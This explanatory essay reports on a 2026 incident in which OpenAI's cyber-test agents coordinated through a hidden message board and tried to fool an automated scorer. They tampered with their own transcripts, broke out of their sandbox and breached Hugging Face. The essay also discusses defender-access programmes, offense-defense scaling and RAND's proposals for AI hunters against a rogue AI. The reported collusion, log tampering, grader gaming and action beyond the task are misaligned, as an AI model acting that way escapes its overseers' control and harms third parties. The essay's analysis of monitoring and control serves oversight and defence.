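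On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. Responders looking into the outage found the intrusion and took the service offline.

OpenAI repaired the flaw, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading incident response still hadn't realized that agents were communicating with each other. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and opened a new message board.

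*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI had also deleted the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board was in use. When it later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model, it found that agents had increasingly shared prohibited information and probed more systems outside their tasks, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded them for it. Boudry and Friederich thought selfishness could evolve in AI only if it built up without designers noticing. The agents' cheating isn't quite the same as selfishness, but it did build up without OpenAI noticing.

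The delays varied widely:

| What the agents did | Began | Who found out, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another | 12 May | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | 2 weeks |
| Took control of the package service | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | 9 days |
| Reached the internet after the rebuild | 8 July | OpenAI, 19–20 July | 11–12 days |
| Entered Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Under 2.5 days |
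| Entered Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |

Hugging Face had no warning, yet it found the agents several times faster than OpenAI, which was running them. OpenAI could observe them better but was used to strange behaviour in its cyber tests. Its responders reviewed the agents' activity in June and judged it tolerable, and more alarms of the same kind might not have changed their minds.

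Hugging Face was also much faster than the ten-day median that Palisade Research cites for detecting an intrusion. That still might not be fast enough for agents that copy themselves. If a copy survived for 58 hours, made one attempt an hour, and succeeded at the 6% rate that Palisade's tests found for later generations, it would make about 3.5 new copies, so the number of copies would grow.

### How Hugging Face noticed

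Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with finding the attack. The company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a connection between several alerts revealed the intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a blog post by the IT company noze, gives a less flattering account, based on the longer report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. It says that several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but Hugging Face underrated their severity and nobody connected them in time.

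Both accounts could be right if the AI found the pattern late. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The agents went from running their first command on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. To prevent that, somebody would have had to act by early Sunday morning.

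The agents took so many actions that the pattern was hard to see. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 July, when the agents were still preparing, and 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour. Failed attempts give defenders more to detect, but in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face said that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful one.

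According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. SANS recommends setting up decoy accounts and servers. Legitimate users have no reason to touch these, so one visit to a decoy is stronger evidence of an intrusion than many ambiguous alerts. Decoys would also be useful to enforcer AI, because agents that try everything they find are likely to try a decoy.

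AI helped most with the investigation. Hugging Face had retrieved the attacking agents' logs from an outside computer the attackers used as a base, and its own AI agents analyzed them in hours instead of days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that the AI-assisted analysis later recovered. If Hugging Face had relied on the simple search, it could have left the attacking agents with working credentials.

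The first models that Hugging Face tried for this work refused much of it because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. GLM-5.2 is the open-weight model that later directed the copying in Anthropic's household-device tests.

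The attacking agents had no such restrictions, since OpenAI had switched theirs off. Hugging Face describes the refusals as a problem for its analysis and doesn't say they delayed the decision to cut the agents off. In a longer attack, the difference in restrictions could matter more. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, and developers could also give trusted defenders early access to less restricted models.

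### What ended the attack

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting the agents' network access. The last action it recorded came at 14:14 UTC that day. The company then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

By then the attack had weakened for another reason. Around the start of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The remaining agents were still able to copy private source code early on 13 July, so Hugging Face couldn't have just waited for the attack to fade. But it might have faced a much larger attack if the coordinators had kept running.

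The damage was limited. According to Hugging Face's report, excerpted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. They didn't alter Hugging Face's public models. According to Forlini, OpenAI also confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts on four other services.

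Agents remained active elsewhere after losing access to Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents broke into the servers that ran OpenAI's own tests, and a security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Three minutes before the responders acted, one agent solved its assigned task in the way OpenAI had intended.

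OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again because it had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after it was attacked, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. A rogue lineage has no owner who could contact its victims, so they would have to work out by themselves what had attacked them.

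OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It also disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it believed that it had shut down everything using the research model or its close relatives, but on 29 July it found one more version, which it also shut down. OpenAI needed nine days to find the last version even though it owned the models and had authority over the computers they ran on. Enforcers looking for copies on other people's machines would not have that ownership or authority.

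### Agents acting together against a monitor

The agents' most important advantage over a single attacker was that some of them could risk failure to help the others. An agent that tests a monitor may lose its own chance of passing. On the message board, agents volunteered for such experiments and reported the results. Some set up automatic messages that would reach the board after their runs ended. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

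One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it chose often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator. The organisation had many faults, including conflicts between agents, and by 13 July the group still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. But the group had gathered information that a lone agent could have obtained only by sacrificing itself.

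Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% joined in quickly and with little persuasion. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. One agent decided to stay out after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious.

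Hendrycks expected copies of one model to favour one another over humans, much as relatives do. The July agents behaved that way, though OpenAI attributes their cooperation to training that rewarded working with other agents. Whatever its cause, this readiness to help is a problem for policing, because an enforcer built on the same model as the agents it watches might respond to the same appeals. It would probably have to read the agents' messages to do its job, and nobody tested in July whether those messages would sway it.

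Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it in small trials, and warn that they may have missed more sophisticated cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, although the agents' preparations were still visible.

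The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, searched for tampering and missed some cases. Complexity and missing data may explain those errors, but a monitor that uses the same model as its targets may also share their blind spots. Checking its work by hand would require the reading it was meant to save.

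Other forms of monitoring might have done better. OpenAI has since expanded a system that uses AI to read its agents' reasoning and alerts staff to signs of cheating or escape. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim calls for caution because OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for. Still, it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. They were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people. Agents that expect someone to read their reasoning might be more careful about what they reveal.

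### Whether the agents went rogue

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration. The July agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A full escape would have required a model to keep running on computers that OpenAI didn't control, which OpenAI's report doesn't describe. The agents also didn't infiltrate Hugging Face by installing a working model there. The small programs they left on its servers, some of which restarted themselves, only carried out instructions from agents still running at OpenAI.

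There was therefore no rogue lineage. The agents recruited hundreds of others, but OpenAI had started all of them and could switch them all off once it understood what was happening. However, the material that agents left in shared storage did outlast individual runs. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. Defenders who shut down a rogue copy would also need to delete its notes and tools, or the next copy could start where it had stopped.

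Some experts object to calling the agents "rogue". In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in very poorly secured sandboxes, and that they communicated because they were rewarded for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack an example of negligence.

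The security expert Bruce Schneier also holds OpenAI responsible. He asks why American prosecutors aren't charging it under the law against computer hacking, and compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. One of his readers replied that prosecutors had proved the worm's author acted intentionally, which would be harder with OpenAI.

OpenAI's findings about its training support Misra's explanation, but the behaviour is no less dangerous, because OpenAI taught it without intending to or noticing. The word "rogue" matters more for deciding who should fix the problem than for judging the danger. If the cause was negligence, better sandboxes and quicker responders could prevent most such attacks, reducing the need for a population of enforcers. Better security would also have helped at Hugging Face, where one misconfigured account gave the agents control of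 several groups of servers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the attack in a September essay. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, and that a network of such agents could cause billions of dollars in damage. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Other experts cited by ABC News find a takeover far-fetched because the internet is so divided.

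The July attack supports part of Amodei's warning. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, found previously unknown flaws and overran Hugging Face's systems in a weekend. But they depended throughout on computers that OpenAI was paying for. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes how an AI could end that dependence by moving to a cloud company's hardware and either paying for it or hiding from whoever does. Its original developer could then no longer shut it down.

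## Giving defenders the strongest cyber models first

Three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began giving selected defenders a model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any it sold to the public. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies want defenders to repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models. If the defenders succeed, a rogue lineage will find fewer machines it can break into.

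### Who received access

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

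In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

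OpenAI's Daybreak program reaches more people. *Daybreak* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for verified specialists, and a partner scheme that lets security companies build the ordinary GPT-5.5 into their products. In August, OpenAI split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that thousands of security professionals had joined Daybreak by November. One member, Max Justicz, runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and looks for software flaws as a hobby. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to search some code in which he had once found a flaw, and two hours later it had found a severe one that could let hackers take over servers running the Ubuntu operating system. To join, he had only needed to upload a photo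 of his driving licence. An attacker with a false identity might also pass this check, but a stricter one would shut out some of the amateurs and small organisations that the programme is supposed to help.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that, by late May, the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

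Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find there. On 2 November it showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
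| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the other reports may be mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. But the security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the backlog.

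There are too few people to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, and then design and test a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. OpenAI cites research which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects examined, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that uses one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Reviewers using OpenAI's equivalent had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed by June. Agents can also write the patches, but in the newest version of Daybreak, engineers still review and test each one before using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

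Both companies have started funding help with the backlog. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which a maintainer with no spare time may not be able to turn into patches. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project pays security researchers to check reports and prepare fixes before passing them to maintainers. Its first five-day sprint produced dozens of accepted patches.

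### From patch to user

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. The usual delay is probably longer, because the average can include only patched flaws, and maintainers had by then patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

Users then have to install the patch. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a repair, so its figures don't include the time users take to install it. The software industry conventionally keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to install it. Some users still don't install patches in time. Blaster infected machines whose owners had ignored a patch for almost four weeks, and Conficker was still on nearly a million machines after six years.

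Defenders can sometimes protect users before those users update their software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. While PHP's maintainers prepared the fix, companies including Cloudflare helped prepare protections for when the flaws became public. The security company Wiz had independently found the same flaws, so attackers might soon have found them too, even if they had been kept secret.

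### What outsiders made of it

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. One of his readers pointed out that without those details, he couldn't be sure how the model compared with others either.

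In AISI's own tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI counts the improvements in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both tested in April, among the largest it has seen. The results contradict the idea that Mythos Preview was nothing special, though they also suggest that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small. The tests measure skill at attacking, which isn't the same as finding flaws in a large body of code.

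Around June, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with its public records. It found 27 repaired flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, although the dashboard's announcement had claimed 88 published security advisories. The records are now more complete, and Anthropic has lowered some of its totals. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because many turned out to be duplicates.

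Fernholz questions whether the companies are spending enough. OpenAI spent $1.2 million scanning Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and found 948 potential flaws, at about $1,270 each. It spent roughly $6 million on a famous problem in fluid dynamics. Christiano's argument that the better-resourced side keeps its lead depends on that side using its resources about as well as its rivals do, and here the side with most of the computing power spent five times as much on a mathematics problem as on searching Linux.

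### Why more searching can help attackers first

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, the improvements don't necessarily cancel out. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why. It expresses the expected success of an attack as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's. People often describe the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 3:1, which implies that $6 million would overcome a $2 million defence.

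Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the level of spending. A wall along half of a country's border is almost useless because an attacker can walk around it, so doubling the spending to finish the wall makes it much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, and Germany invaded across it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

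Finding software flaws is similar to defending a border. When both sides have found few flaws, defenders have missed most of the ones attackers find, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more to use. Once defenders have found nearly every flaw, further searching gives attackers almost nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, which they doubt is possible in missile defence. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), their shorter article for War on the Rocks, cites Schneier's expectation that people will eventually be able to find and patch every flaw in a given program.

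A small example shows the pattern. A program has *N* = 100 flaws. Attackers find any given flaw at a rate *a* of 0.1 a year and defenders at a rate *d* of 0.2, so defenders search twice as fast. Users install each patch after a delay *L*. After a time *T*, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

*N*(1 − e^(−*aT*)) × e^(−*d*(*T* − *L*))

The first factor after *N* is the share of flaws that attackers have found, and the last is the share that defenders hadn't found early enough for users to have the patch by now. Better AI then multiplies both search rates by the same amount. After one year, the number of usable flaws is:

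| Search speed of both sides | Patches installed at once | Patches installed after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 8 |
| 5 times faster | 14 | 19 |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 14 |
| 20 times faster | 2 | 4 |
| 40 times faster | Under 1 | Under 1 |

Defenders search twice as fast as attackers in every row. A fivefold improvement in AI still makes defenders less safe, but a fortyfold improvement makes them almost completely safe. The delay makes the dangerous period in between worse and longer.

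The year-end totals also leave out some harm done during the year. If patches took effect immediately, attackers would eventually find 33 of the 100 flaws before defenders did, at any search speed. If patches take three months to reach users, attackers find 35 flaws before users have the patch when both sides search at the original speed, and 60 when both search 20 times faster. Faster searching shortens the time each of those flaws stays usable, but a rogue agent may need only an hour to install a copy of itself on a machine. Faster searching without faster patching could therefore help a rogue lineage spread even while software was becoming more secure.

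### Whether the flaws run out

The example assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but developers keep writing new code. If they add ten flaws a month and users take three months to install each patch, about 30 flaws will be open at any time, even if both sides find each one immediately. To do better, developers have to catch flaws before releasing the code. Anthropic's partners already use Mythos Preview for this, and Daybreak can check each proposed change to a program.

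Better models can also find flaws that earlier ones missed. After Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws in Firefox, OpenAI used a newer model and found 81 that it described as novel. The lower number could mean that fewer flaws remain, but different companies ran the two searches, using different methods on different versions of the browser, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Firefox clearly still had flaws after one thorough search with Mythos Preview.

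If defenders always have the strongest model, they only need to find and fix the flaws that attackers' weaker models could find, not every flaw. How many they can fix depends on how long they keep their lead.

### How long the head start lasts

Open-weight models limit defenders' lead, since nobody can recall them or reliably keep safeguards on them. In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models, whose weights developers keep private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

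AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse on the network attack. One long attempt with DeepSeek cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for either Claude model, so an attacker could make some 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

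AISI warns that these results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months.

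If the 4-to-7-month lag had applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have got an equivalent open-weight model between August and early November. At the start of November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches. Defenders needed more time than the usual lag would have given them, and they seem to have got it.

Suppose that in the earlier example both sides search 20 times faster than at first, and defenders get the new model four months before attackers do. If patches take three months to install, only the flaws found in the first month, 28% of the total, are closed in time. With a seven-month lead, 74% would be closed in time. If defenders can't lengthen the four-month lead, they could close 63% by getting users to install patches within one month.

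Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that wide access to capable models could favour defenders by making flaws easier to find and fix. That is probably true for a company that can repair its own software within days, but a head start of any length does not help the owner of a device that no longer gets updates.

### Where patches don't help

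According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find flaws faster than defenders can patch them. All three bodies advise on computer security and support AI-assisted defence.

Some organisations hardly try to keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A company that does nothing while attackers improve never leaves the stage at which attackers gain. Cheap Android TV boxes, which hardly anybody secures, are an extreme case.

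Attackers can also bypass the software and deceive the people who use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a discussion among about 50 experts in July 2025, before the models in these programmes existed. Several expected AI to help defenders close flaws quickly, and attackers to respond by relying more on impersonation and fraud. One said that defenders were much weaker in that area. AI can help there too, although people's trust in a familiar voice can't be patched like a software flaw. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

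Defending against biological attacks is harder still. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Even if defenders with the best model did find a treatment, they would have to manufacture it and get it to everyone at risk, which takes far longer than sending out a software update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that tools built for defence can also help attackers.

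### Is hardening the world worth attempting?

Hardening means making targets more difficult to damage or take over. Its appeal is that it works whoever the attacker is. A developer can train its own AI to behave well, but this does nothing about a stolen model or an open-weight one that somebody has retrained to cause harm. A secure power station is protected against these models and against human criminals.

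Securing every target would be difficult because power grids, water systems, weapons, hospitals and cars all contain software, and many of them run for decades. Disconnecting equipment from the internet helps, but the Stuxnet worm reached disconnected machinery at an Iranian nuclear site on portable drives. People with access can also be tricked or bribed. An operator could require three people to approve any dangerous action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of them independently, it would have a 0.1% chance of persuading all three, but if the same lie would work on everyone, the extra people would add very little protection. Hardening these systems also takes years, and AI might improve faster than people can replace old equipment. Hardening offers little protection against a weapon nobody has thought of yet.

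These are strong reasons to doubt that hardening could prevent every disaster, but slowing a rogue lineage is a more modest goal. Defences that stop most attempts may bring the reproduction number below 1. If a copy survives for 58 hours and makes one attempt an hour, cutting the success rate from 6% to 1% would lower the number from about 3.5 to 0.6, and the lineage would shrink.

The average can mislead, because an agent will look for the weakest machines. If 90% of suitable computers become impossible to enter and the rest stay as they were, an agent that can recognise the weak ones will succeed as often as before until it runs out of them. Hardening would then limit the lineage's eventual size but not stop its early growth. Bringing neglected machines up to an ordinary standard would therefore do more against replicators than making well-defended ones safer, but the early-access programmes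 began with some of the most capable companies in the world. Those companies write software that billions of people use, so their patches can also reach neglected machines that still receive updates.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that pushing the balance towards defence is probably more useful than asking which side it favours. That seems right for software, where hardening brings benefits even if no AI ever goes rogue. Hardening can keep rogue agents out of a machine, but it does little about copies that are already running, which somebody still has to remove.

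## RAND's study of AI built to destroy a rogue AI

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, has examined how a government might remove a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) compares three last resorts: releasing AI tools to fight the rogue AI, shutting down the internet, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. He thinks the AI tools are the most likely to work but calls them highly speculative.

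### The emergency Vermeer assumes

In Vermeer's scenario, a rogue AI is running in many countries, or soon will be, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It has access to machinery as well as computers, and it can survive without people to maintain it. He considers only responses that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. This excludes cutting power to particular data centres and deterring or persuading the AI, though he expects such measures to be important in any wider plan.

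Few responses have that reach. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, warns in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that AI can run on computers outside American jurisdiction. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the British government rejected a national kill switch because people could host the same model elsewhere. Self-spreading software could cross borders without anyone's agreement, but Welchia did the same and disrupted networks it was supposed to protect.

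### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's AI tools would be narrow systems with little or no freedom to choose their own goals. Digital vermin would copy themselves onto the computers where the rogue AI was running and use up the processing power it needed. Vermeer adapted the idea from his colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation onto real computers. Hunter/killer AI would instead search infected systems for the rogue AI and remove it.

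| Requirement | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Break into new systems and keep running there | Break into new systems and keep running there |
| Beating the rogue AI | Modify themselves fast enough to colonise new systems and compete for computing power | Disrupt, contain or remove an adaptable opponent with large resources |
| Staying under control | Preferably have a kill switch | Remain under human control or be reliably aligned |

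Vermeer assumes that AI tools could break into computers, since the rogue AI would presumably have shown that AI can do this. But the tools would have to get into computers that the rogue AI already controlled and might have secured against rivals. If defenders had spent years patching software, they would also have made it harder for their own tools to get in. Owners could let a tool in themselves, but many wouldn't know that they needed one.

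Digital vermin would work only if the rogue AI couldn't delete them. If a computer divided its processing time equally among nine vermin and one rogue copy, the copy would run at a tenth of its normal speed. If the copy then took ten times as long to copy itself and survived no longer than before, its reproduction number would fall by 90%. The vermin would also slow the owner's programs on every computer they reached, including those without a rogue copy.

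Vermeer treats the vermin's kill switch as optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The switch could also fail because vermin that modified themselves and passed on the changes would meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Any that had lost the switch would survive the order to stop. If one in a million had lost it, a population of 100 million would leave 100 survivors, which would themselves be a rogue lineage.

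Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* compares the plan to bringing cane toads to Australia in the 1930s. The toads did little to the beetles they were supposed to eat, but they killed many other animals and still damage the environment.

### Whether a controlled hunter could win

A hunter has to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. A hunter with less independence than the rogue AI might lose to it, while one with as much independence might go rogue too. He suggests pairing the hunter with a guardrail AI that supervises it, but the supervision might make the hunter less effective. Nate Soares, coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox he was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

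Events in 2026 support both sides of this dilemma. Safeguards hampered Hugging Face's AI-assisted investigation of the July attack, while the attacking agents worked without them. A hunter would have to act more aggressively than those investigators did, so its developers would probably have to remove many of the same safeguards.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber work. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One created fake identities to try to get malicious code approved for a public software project, but a human maintainer refused.

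At that rate, 10,000 hunters doing one run each would produce about 800 runs with unsanctioned actions. Training designed for hunters might lower the rate. AISI found no real-world harm, and it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. Hunters that had copied themselves onto thousands of other people's computers would be much harder to isolate.

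A guardrail AI would have to notice when a hunter misbehaved. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. Running the same monitor repeatedly would help with those 12 but probably not with the 20 it always missed.

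Even when a monitor detects a possible problem, people may respond too slowly. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive an alert must pause the agents' activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Some of the successful replications in Palisade's tests took 30 minutes or less. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems, which would be faster but would also let a false alarm stop the hunters while they are fighting a rogue AI.

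A rogue AI may face the same dilemma if it wants to improve itself. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical model that flees its developer partly because a successor it designed might not share its goals. A rogue AI with that worry could still make exact copies of itself, but it would improve more slowly, and a hunter that needed human approval for upgrades would have a better chance of keeping up.

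### What data centres can make up for

Vermeer thinks greater computing power might let a controlled hunter win. The rogue AI might have to gather resources from scattered devices and get past their defences, while hunters could use whole data centres. This would help if a system's capability depends in practice on its computing power, as Christiano's argument about the growth race also suggests.

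If human checks slowed each hunter to a tenth of a rogue agent's speed, defenders would need a million hunters to match 100,000 rogue agents. Based on Wijk's estimates, a million hunters running a very large model would use about 530,000 chips and cost $4.7 billion a year. A rich government could pay that in an emergency if it could take over enough chips quickly. More computing power can make up for the hunters' slowness, but not for a lack of legal permission or for blind spots that all the hunters share.

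Vermeer's counterpoint is also hard to reconcile with the emergency he assumes. An AI that had to scavenge for computing power might not be an imminent threat to civilisation, while one embedded in key systems and able to manage without people might control its own data centres. Hunters would have their biggest advantage early, before the rogue AI had gained many resources. But at that stage governments might not need hunters, because they might be able to cut the AI's power or close its accounts.

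Keeping the hunters in data centres could also make them easier to control. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, hunters could enter infected machines remotely without installing copies of their model on them. Their operators would still be able to shut them down, although a rogue AI could try to cut the network connection or attack the data centre.

### Why pulses and shutdowns look worse

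A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows would reduce it tenfold. The attack might therefore spare computers in data centres while wrecking power grids that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack on them and retaliate.

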